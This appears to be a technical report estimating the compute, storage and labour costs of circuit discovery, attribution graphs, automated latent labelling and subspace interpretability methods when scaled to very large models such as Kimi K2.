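The Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B remains one of the largest searches over individual edges. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether the model evaluates expressions such as "(True and False) or True" the same way when given an instruction as when given three worked examples. Out of 3.9 million edges, they found a circuit of 1,041 for instructions and one of 1,464 for examples. The instruction circuit answered 79 percent of questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for the full model. The example circuit answered 87 percent correctly, compared with 89 percent for the full model. The two circuits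 shared 653 edges.

Even circuits this sparse were too large to interpret fully, and Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small region involving two heads. When they repeated searches on GPT-2 small from different starting points, pairs of circuits typically shared 50 to 70 percent of their combined edges. Each search therefore finds one of several circuits that reproduce the behaviour, and an edge that appears in only one run deserves little weight.

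Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and say that ACDC ran out of memory above 1.4 billion. Their circuits consist of dictionary latents and leave out attention heads, so their results are not comparable with those of the searches above. They also compare their method with testing every possible subset of nodes, which takes exponential time. ACDC doesn't do that, so the theoretical saving over existing methods is much smaller than they imply.

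### Searches without a full backward pass

Some newer methods avoid backpropagating through the whole model, which would let researchers use them with quantised weights and inference servers. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits in saved activations. It predicts each activation from those in earlier layers by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero:

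minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X holds the saved activations, and a non-zero entry in A is an edge. The model runs only forwards, once per prompt.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits. It made 3.2 errors per circuit on average, compared with 3.0 for EAP-IG and 3.6 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per circuit, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP.

This threefold advantage may not last on large models. The number of coefficients in a regression between every pair of individual activations grows with d² and with the square of the number of sites. With two sites per layer, Gemma 2 9B would need 45 billion coefficients, almost five times its parameter count, and K2 would need about 380 billion. CircuitLasso is practical at that size only if the researcher limits it to a few layers. In their largest experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, Yin and colleagues used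 it to find dictionary latents that predict a person's profession or gender, but did not trace a circuit through the model.

CircuitLasso never changes an activation, so it also finds correlations. In GPT-2 small, it connected a latent for words like "himself" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and attribute it to words that often occur in the same sentence. They present the method as a way to find the outline of a circuit, not the size of each causal effect. CircuitLasso could replace the gradient screen when a backward pass is unavailable, as long as the researcher tests the edges it proposes by patching them.

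*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. ACC++ starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. To find which earlier components made each head attend where it did, it removes their contributions from the head's input until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads it has found. It computes gradients only through the attention calculation of a single head.

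On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, the average IOI circuit had 87 components and 215 edges. The circuits differed systematically with the wording of the prompt, which averaging over prompts would hide. ACC++ explains why heads attend where they do but not what the MLPs compute, so it would miss much of a behaviour such as arithmetic.

### What remains feasible on K2

The table below compares the searches on the same 100 prompt pairs of 100 tokens, at Goodfire's measured speed of 1,750 tokens per second per GPU. The gradient rows are based on the optimistic assumption that a backward pass runs as efficiently as a forward pass.

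| Search on Kimi K2 | Passes over the prompts, or equivalent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or RelP, all components | 3 | 0.005 |
| EAP, all edges | 8 | 0.01 |
| AtP*, all components | 66 | 0.1 |
| Exact patching, a shortlist of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Exact patching, all heads and MLPs | 3,965 | 6.3 |
| ACDC on the 10,000 best edges | 10,000 | 16 |
| Exact patching, all heads and MLPs at each position | 396,500 | 630 |
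| Exact patching or ACDC, all edges | 23 million | 36,000 |
| Exact patching, all active neurons at each position | 110 million | 176,000 |

The searches in the last two rows are too expensive for routine work. At $2 per GPU-hour, a search over all the edges would cost about $73,000. A company could pay for one such search, but not for one on every behaviour it wanted to understand. Full ACDC's 23 million tests must also run one after another.

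A gradient screen followed by exact patching of the best candidates takes less than two GPU-hours. Kramár and colleagues recommend this combination because exact patching reveals any component whose effect the screen overestimated. Syed and colleagues similarly found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better circuits than EAP alone. On K2, the same procedure with 10,000 edges would take about two hours on one server. Most of the effort would go into getting the backward pass to work.

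Without a backward pass, a researcher can patch larger components first. In K2, patching each of the 61 attention blocks and 61 MLPs, then every head in the ten most important attention blocks, would take 762 passes, or 1.2 GPU-hours. This kind of grouping can miss two heads in the same block whose opposite effects cancel out, and Kramár and colleagues found it less efficient than attribution patching.

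The shortlist alone doesn't show whether the screen missed an important component, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components. They compare the results when a given component is in the subset with the results when it isn't, which gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the screen could have missed. Across many prompts, they found that this check took far less compute than patching 1,024 shortlisted components on every prompt.

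## Tracing circuits through latents and labelling them

Patching can show that an MLP matters for an answer without showing what it contributes, because the same MLP takes part in many unrelated computations. An attribution graph splits the MLP's contribution into latents. Building one requires a transcoder on every layer, which only has to be trained once, and a new computation for each prompt. A person or another language model then has to read the graph.

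### Building the graph

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the latents active at each position and the most likely next tokens. Each layer and position also has an error node for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. An edge shows how much one node adds directly to another.

Attention and normalisation are nonlinear, so to make these contributions add up, Ameisen and colleagues run the model once on the prompt and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. They then compute the edges one target latent at a time:

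1. Place the target's encoder vector (the direction it reads) in the residual stream at its own layer and position.
2. Run a backward pass from there through the attention heads and residual connections, but not through the MLPs. At every earlier layer ℓ and position, this gives a vector g showing how a change there would affect the target's input.
3. For each earlier latent s, take the dot products of its decoder vectors with g, add them up over the layers it writes to, and multiply by its activation a:

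edge from s to t = aₛ × Σ (decoder vector of s at layer ℓ) · g at layer ℓ

If a latent for Texas has an activation of 5 and its dot products sum to 0.4, it adds 2 to the input of the target latent, which might promote the word "Austin". All the edges into a latent add up to its total input, so comparing the two checks the code.

One backward pass gives every edge into one latent, so a full graph takes as many passes as there are active latents. The dot products add little compute, at most 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 100-token prompt on K2, compared with about 10¹⁷ for the backward passes.

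### Why length matters more than model size

The number of active latents is L0 times the number of tokens T, and a backward pass with frozen weights takes up to 2N FLOP per token. The total is therefore at most

2N × L0 × T²

Ameisen and colleagues describe the compute for tracing a circuit as linear in the number of active latents. A longer prompt has more active latents and makes each pass longer, so compute grows with the square of the prompt's length.

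Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an L0 of 235 across all layers, so a 100-token prompt would have 23,500 active latents. The table assumes the same L0 for CLTs on the two reference models and estimates GPU time from the speed Goodfire measured on K2.

| Prompt length | Active latents | Gemma 2 9B, FLOP | Kimi K2, FLOP | Kimi K2, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.37 |
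| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 37 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.35 million | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3,700 |

Moving from Gemma to K2 multiplies the compute by 3.5, while moving from a 100-token question to a 10,000-token reasoning trace multiplies it by 10,000. The full graph for that trace would take more than seven times as much compute as Goodfire used to collect its 3 billion activations. Storing a 16-bit number for every pair of nodes would take about 14 TB, compared with 1.4 GB for the 100-token question.

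These estimates are on the high side because the backward pass skips the MLPs. The experts hold 24 billion of the 32.6 billion weights K2 applies to each token, so good software could cut the compute to about a quarter. Skipping the experts also avoids the difficulty of running a backward pass through K2 Thinking's 4-bit weights.

A full graph of a long trace would at least be reusable. The edges between latents don't depend on which output token the researcher wants to explain, so explaining another token in the same trace would take only a few more passes.

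### Tracing the most influential latents

Most of those passes are for latents that barely affect the answer. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid them by working backwards from the output. They compute the edges into the output, estimate which latents influence it most, and compute the edges into those. They then update the estimates and repeat until they reach a set number of latents.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for building these graphs. It supports such a limit, and its package page gives a default of 7,500 latents. With a fixed limit, compute grows only in proportion to prompt length, so the 10,000-token trace on K2 would take 12 GPU-hours instead of 3,700. However, 7,500 is only 0.3 percent of the active latents in that trace. At Haiku's L0, the limit leaves out some active latents for any prompt longer than 32 tokens.

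Nobody has shown how much of a long computation such a small sample captures. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed graphs for contexts of thousands of tokens as an open question, and researchers have mostly avoided the problem since. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traced only selected tokens in each chain of reasoning.

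Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using transcoders with 16,000 latents per layer for circuit work instead of 262,000, because the computation can become very large on bigger models. The formula above doesn't include width, so at the same L0 the narrower transcoders save memory but not backward passes. For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, the wide set takes about 350 GB at 16 bits and the narrow set about 22 GB.

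L0 affects the number of passes, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, it adds up across layers. Even the sparsest transcoders in that release have 10 to 20 active latents per layer, or 620 to 1,240 per token on the 27B model, roughly three to five times Haiku's 235. But training for a very low L0 is not a good way to reduce the number of passes. Lindsey and colleagues got better graphs by training transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as they wanted in the final graph and then pruning.

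### Pruning

Pruning makes a graph readable, but it saves no backward passes if the researcher has already computed the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They multiply these shares along every path to the output and add up the paths. If A is the matrix of shares, the sum over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

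They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth as many nodes and one five-hundredth as many edges. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how changing the node threshold affects the result. Completeness, explained below, measures how much of the computation the remaining graph accounts for.

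| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 to 236 nodes raises completeness by 0.17 but gives the reader four times as many nodes to interpret. The 100-token prompt with 23,500 active latents would still have over 2,000 nodes after typical pruning.

### Measured time and memory

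Hanna and colleagues recommend 15 GB of GPU memory for running their library on Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so it takes little more GPU memory than the model alone. This would help even more on K2, where a CLT with 30 million latents would take 14 TB at 16 bits, but the decoder vectors of the 23,500 latents active on a 100-token prompt would take only 10 GB.

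Hanna and colleagues give no running times. Lin (2025) says in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, returns a graph for Gemma 2 2B in a few seconds. That fits the formula, which gives about 1.5 seconds for 7,500 latents and a 15-token prompt at 0.4 petaflop/s.

Less optimised software can be much slower. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the library to Gemma 3 models that process images. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, with the same limit of 7,500 latents. If the image and question totalled 300 tokens, the formula would give at most five minutes, even for the largest Gemma 3 model.

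In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder latents. They keep only neurons that contribute more than a set fraction of the output's score. With four GPUs, they traced 10,000 short addition prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours, or about 9 GPU-seconds per prompt, and they also ran the method on Qwen3 32B. They cite their own earlier work, which found neuron circuits about as sparse as dictionary circuits. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons scored substantially worse than transcoder latents on automated tests of interpretability, even after setting weak activations to zero. Neurons are a sensible first choice for a model without transcoders because they require no extra training, but they may take longer to interpret.

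### The price of a label

A graph of unlabelled latents explains very little. Automated labelling starts by running the model and dictionary over a large body of text and saving the passages where each latent is most active. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description. The reading costs

latents × passages per latent × tokens per passage × price per token

The first step, collecting passages, takes fairly little compute because all the latents share it. Draye and colleagues use a single pass over about 10 million tokens. For 30 million latents on K2, such a pass would take around five GPU-hours. With an L0 of 235, latents would activate 78 times on average, but rare ones might activate once or never, so labelling them would require much more text.

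The price estimate assumes that K2 itself writes the labels. At Goodfire's speed and $2 per GPU-hour, processing a million input tokens costs about 32 cents. The table assumes passages of 50 tokens, with 20 passages for writing a label and 100 for checking it, and excludes the tokens K2 generates.

| Task | Tokens read per latent | 1 million latents | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one label | 1,000 | $320 | $9,500 |
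| Check one label | 5,000 | $1,600 | $48,000 |
| Check 20 candidate labels | 100,000 | $32,000 | $950,000 |

Checking a label costs more because the passages used to write it can't show whether it is too broad. If a latent responds only to cities in Texas, the label "cities" fits every passage where it is active. The checker also needs passages about cities outside Texas, where the latent is inactive. Random inactive passages make the test too easy because few of them mention cities. If one passage in 10,000 fits the label, finding 50 of them in ordinary text would mean reading 25 million tokens, at a cost of about $8 for a single latent. Having a model write such passages is much cheaper, but they may not resemble real text.

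Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they thought, from ordinary examples, that one latent in Haiku responded to sums ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could tell because they had plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for a latent related to refusals, because no one can list every relevant prompt.

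Labels can also miss a latent's role if the labeller sees only the text that activates it. In Lin's example, the older method labelled a latent "citation numbers". A newer method, which also shows the labeller the tokens that come next, labelled it "say 8" because the next token was always an 8. The newer method favours very short labels, and Lin warns that it may miss subtle patterns in longer texts.

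Someone who only wants to read a few graphs has little reason to label a whole dictionary. At the same prices, writing and checking 20 candidate labels for each of 200 latents in a pruned graph would cost about $6. A complete set of labels is more useful for searching the dictionary for unexpected concepts.

### Human reading time

People still do much of the interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but found human ones more reliable. They also sorted latents with similar roles into groups called supernodes, partly because latents are often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. No automated method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

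According to a Neuronpedia video quoted in the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an experienced person takes about two hours to interpret the circuit for one prompt. At $100 an hour, that is $200 of labour, compared with 75 cents of GPU time for the full 100-token graph on K2. A thousand prompts would take one person about a year of full-time work.

According to the summary site Knowledge Atlas, only about a quarter of the prompts in Anthropic's 2025 work gave satisfying insight. If each attempt takes two hours, each satisfying explanation takes about eight. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different settings and a reader may give up early on a bad graph.

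Automation could greatly reduce this time. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures how latents respond to a set of test prompts and groups the latents by their responses. Building a graph, grouping its latents and simplifying the result takes 14 to 24 minutes on one small GPU.

Arora and colleagues' pipeline automates more of the work. For each neuron, it computes which input tokens drive the activation and which output tokens the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models write up to 20 descriptions of each group, and another model scores each description by trying to predict the profile from it alone. On eight groups people had selected for the Dallas question, the automated descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.81 and the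 expert's 0.65.

That comparison favours the language models, because the pipeline kept the best of 20 attempts using the same kind of score that the comparison used. Tests on the traced model are more convincing. Without human labels, the pipeline found a group and labelled it "Dallas Texas", and switching that group off cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent, though a fifth of the answers became incoherent. Switching off another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced harmful answers to zero. But Arora and colleagues think this group handles instruction-following in general, which would make its label misleading. A researcher still has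 to choose the number of groups and test the ones that matter.

### Gaps in the graph

Error nodes are the most visible sign of a bad graph. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a circuit cannot be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled capitals, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand, but they differ from the text used to train transcoders.

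Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents and prompt tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through latents. If every node on a four-step path gets 85 percent of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.85 but the replacement score is only 0.85⁴, or about 0.52.

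This helps explain why CLTs do better than separate transcoders. On one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT and the separate transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The rule above predicts 0.60 and 0.40 when we use the average path lengths they report for another prompt, 2.3 and 3.7 steps.

Draye and colleagues report higher scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. Both models are much smaller than those anyone would want to audit. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed work by five research groups and say that error nodes often block the important circuits altogether.

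A graph can also score well but miss the main step. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows information moving from option B to the answer. It doesn't show why the model attended to option B, because the method freezes attention. Explaining one head's attention would mean considering pairs of latents, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. For the last token of a 100-token prompt, up to 235 latents at that token could each pair with up to 23,500 across the prompt. That is up to 5.5 million pairs per head, and K2 has 3,904 heads. The graph also leaves out latents that other latents have suppressed. To find those, researchers usually have to compare graphs from several prompts.

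### Testing the graph's predictions

Even a graph with few errors describes the replacement model, which may not work like the original. To test the graph, researchers change a latent's activation in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. They applied each removal over three layers, starting at the latent's own, and measured the latents downstream. In a separate test of the whole replacement model, they found that its differences from the original grew over later layers.

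Some successful tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only effects that pass through other latents are informative. Researchers also often have to change latents by very large amounts. To make Gemma 2 2B answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their usual activation. This shows that the latents can change the answer, but not that the graph correctly describes their normal effects.

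Each test takes a forward pass, so testing every latent takes as many passes as building the full graph. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to locate edited facts, patching used the most compute, at 10.3 GPU-hours for 24 edits and about 154,000 patches, or a quarter of a second per patch. Testing also took longer than extraction in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), whose circuits are made of model components. On a 13-billion-parameter model, extracting circuits for 100 short texts took three hours, and checking whether they reproduced the model's predictions took 32 hours.

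If a researcher only wants to know the effects of a few changes to latents, making the changes directly can be faster than building a graph to predict them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested graphs for this purpose. An improved type of graph cut the median error from 0.564 to 0.033 in one setting and from 0.790 to 0.017 in another, with almost no extra time. But building that graph and using it to predict the effects of up to 96 changes took longer than computing those effects exactly.

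## Restricting the analysis to a subspace, a domain or a few layers

Most of the costs so far assume that a researcher wants to study complete activations on all kinds of text, often at every layer. A narrower question allows a smaller analysis. Training a dictionary on one layer takes 12dFT FLOP for width d, F latents and T tokens, and each restriction shrinks different parts of the cost:

| Restriction | Forward passes | Dictionary training | Activation storage |
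|---|---|---|---|
| r directions instead of d | unchanged | falls by d/r | falls by d/r |
| One domain of text | fall with T | falls with F × T | falls with T |
| Fewer layers | unchanged, unless the run can stop early | falls with L, or L² for a cross-layer transcoder | falls with L |

### A 512-direction dictionary on Kimi K2

Suppose a researcher wants to study one layer of K2 and expects the relevant information to lie in a 512-dimensional subspace of its 7,168-dimensional residual stream. Let P be a 7,168 × 512 matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace. Multiplying each activation by Pᵀ leaves 512 numbers, which the researcher stores and uses to train an ordinary dictionary. Multiplying a latent's decoder vector by P turns it back into a direction in the full residual stream, so the researcher can still use it to steer the model.

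The projection takes 2 × 7,168 × 512, or 7.3 million, FLOP per token. For the 3 billion tokens that Goodfire collected and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the costs are:

| | All 7,168 dimensions | 512 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Projection | none | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Dictionary training | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Total compute | 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
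| Stored activations, at 16 bits | 43 TB | 3.1 TB |
| Dictionary weights | 1.9 billion | 134 million |

The projection cuts storage and dictionary-training compute by a factor of 14, but it cuts total compute by only 14 percent because K2 still has to process every token. With 16.8 million latents, dictionary training accounts for most of the total compute, so the projection cuts the total by a factor of nine. A researcher who has already stored the full activations gets the 14-fold reduction in compute however many latents the dictionary has.

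Projecting the activations on the GPU before copying them to the CPU also reduces the amount of data transferred. Saving the projections onto 512 directions at all 61 layers would take 187 TB, compared with 2.6 PB for the complete vectors.

### Choosing the directions

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Finding them requires no labels and little compute. On K2, computing the covariance matrix of a million activations takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute for the forward passes that produce them.

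But a small set of principal components loses most of the variance in a residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set aside the first component in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the next 64 left 69 percent of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 59 percent, and a sparse autoencoder left 25 percent. Different tokens seem to use different small sets of directions, so no small fixed set works for all of them.

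Variance is also a poor measure of a direction's importance. A direction with a value of 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise has a variance of about 0.01, while one that carries noise of size 1 on every token has a variance of about 1. Keeping only the top principal components could therefore retain the noise and discard the first direction, even if it is a rare warning sign.

Contrast directions avoid this problem when the researcher can name the properties to study. Fitting 512 difference-of-means vectors with 144 examples each would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP on K2, half a percent of the compute for Goodfire's forward passes. The resulting subspace contains the properties the researcher named. The dictionary may split these into finer ones, but it will probably miss anything unrelated to them.

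A component's weights can also define a subspace. Each expert in K2 computes only 2,048 hidden values before writing to the residual stream, so its output lies in a subspace of at most 2,048 dimensions. A dictionary for one expert's output could work in that subspace with 3.5 times less compute, without losing any information.

The combined output of all the attention heads in a layer has a less exact limit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, 2025) studied 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only the strongest components of each type of activation and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. To recover 99 percent of the performance lost by zeroing the activation, they needed 39 percent of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95 percent for MLP outputs and 97 percent for the residual stream.

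If K2 is similar, a faithful subspace of its residual stream would need nearly 7,000 dimensions, so a 512-direction dictionary is only useful for specific questions. About 2,800 dimensions would be enough for attention outputs, and projecting onto them would cut the compute needed for dictionary training by a factor of 2.6.

Wang and colleagues instead kept the dictionary at full width but projected its randomly chosen starting directions onto the subspace of the activations' strongest components. Latents that start outside this subspace have little to respond to, which may be why so many of them die. On attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of dead latents in a million-latent dictionary fell from 87 percent to below 1 percent when they combined this starting point with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only latents with a non-zero gradient.

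This doesn't change the FLOP count of a training run, but the run produces almost eight times as many working latents. With the new starting point alone, many latents still died at the largest sizes. The method helped only marginally at sites that use nearly all their dimensions, so it wouldn't help most residual-stream dictionaries much.

### Learning a subspace by intervention

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions that a model uses for a particular variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace trying possible locations one by one. The researcher has to start with a hypothesis about the steps the model takes.

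Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price fell between two bounds. One hypothesis was that Alpaca first works out whether the price is above the lower bound, then combines this with a check of the upper bound. To test for the lower-bound variable, the method goes through these steps:

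1. Pick two prompts, a base and a source. For example, the base asks whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source asks whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50.
2. Work out what the hypothesis predicts if the base prompt takes its lower-bound variable from the source. The price now counts as above the lower bound and is still below the upper one, so the answer should change from no to yes.
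3. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations h_base and h_source at one layer and token.
4. Replace the part of h_base that lies in a k-dimensional subspace:

   h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

   where R is a d × k matrix of perpendicular unit vectors.
5. Run the remaining layers on h_new, compare the answer with the prediction, and use the gradient to adjust R. The model's own weights stay frozen.

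The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

In the original method, researchers have to choose k and repeat the search for each value they try. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns k too. It rotates the whole activation with a d × d matrix and learns soft boundaries that mark which rotated coordinates to swap. The boundaries sharpen during training until each coordinate is either swapped completely or not at all.

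The lower-bound hypothesis scored 0.90, and a version with a variable for each bound scored 0.86. Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 0.85. Two other hypotheses, including one in which the model computes the midpoint of the range, scored 0.70 and 0.72, not far above the 0.60 they scored with random rotations. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions. The same share of K2's width would be 360 to 720 directions, so 512 is a reasonable size for studying one variable.

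### What the search costs

Each training pair needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the layers above the intervention. That is at most 6N FLOP per token, so

compute ≤ 6N × tokens per prompt × pairs × passes over the data

Wu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs and three passes, which comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on Alpaca with prompts of 100 tokens. They report about 1.5 hours per run on one A100, which would mean a plausible speed of 47 teraflop/s. On K2, the same run would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three GPU-hours at the speed Goodfire measured, again assuming that a backward pass runs as efficiently as a forward pass. It would also need a working backward pass through K2's 4-bit weights.

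Each run covers only one layer, one token position and one hypothesis. All of Wu and colleagues' experiments took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. On K2, searching 61 layers and ten token positions, with three random starts for each combination, would take about 5,200 GPU-hours, or about ten times the compute of Goodfire's forward passes.

Patching complete activations first can avoid most of those runs. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) did this to find the token that mattered most, then learned a subspace at that token. On K2, patching all 610 combinations of layer and position on 100 prompt pairs would take about one GPU-hour.

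The size of the rotation matrix can also become a problem. For K2 it has 51 million entries, and software usually keeps it orthogonal with a matrix exponential. Computing this exactly takes a number of operations proportional to d³, according to *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026). For a single token, that is still little computation compared with running K2. But Wu and colleagues calculated that rotating ten of Alpaca's token positions together would require a matrix of 1.6 billion entries, too large to train on one A100. A researcher who fixes k in advance, as in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, needs only the d × k matrix, which has 3.7 million entries for K2 with k = 512.

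### Effects that patching creates

A subspace can pass the intervention test even if the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network. Its input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value never affects the output, and the second could but is always zero, so the network copies its input through the third.

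Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value unchanged. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the source input. The output changes because the patch takes half the difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, and adds it to the second, which is normally zero.

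MLPs in ordinary transformers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 activation values to 768, so it has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, along which changes to the activation don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in the IOI task, once in an MLP and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell in each case, with 100 percent meaning that the preference disappeared.

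| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The complete activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the three attention heads that read the name order defined the null space. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the MLP's full activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The same problem occurred with 100-dimensional subspaces. An effective direction could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones.

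Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these effects are real facts about distributed representations, and that the null-space test can reject good explanations. In the tiny network, they apply the test to the third value, which does carry the signal. Removing its null-space part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the correct direction appears to fail the test.

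That result depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. It is shorter than one unit, and patching along a direction requires a unit vector. After rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also passes the test. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the example is too small to show whether the test works.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components share this job, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half is important. Still, the contrast with the complete MLP patch is good evidence that this direction doesn't show what the MLP normally does. The residual-stream direction changed 74.8 percent of answers and held up in every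 comparison.

The residual stream is safer because all information passing from earlier to later layers at that token must go through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reduces the risk further by dividing the stream into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, without optimising for the effect of a patch. A patch to the residual stream can still combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that ordinary patching, Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoders all commonly produce activations unlike natural ones.

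### Testing what the restriction discarded

The cheapest check is to patch the complete activation, the chosen subspace and its complement separately. The complement is everything the projection throws away:

h_new = h_base + (I − RRᵀ)(h_source − h_base)

| Complete activation | Chosen subspace | Complement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large | Small | The subspace contains the variable |
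| Large effect | Small | Large | The subspace misses it |
| Large effect | Large | Large | Both parts carry it |
| Small effect | Large | Varies | The patch may be creating the effect |

The effects may not add up, because later layers are nonlinear. Doing all these runs on K2 with 100 prompt pairs of 100 tokens would take about half a GPU-minute, so there is little reason to skip them before a harvest that takes several hundred GPU-hours.

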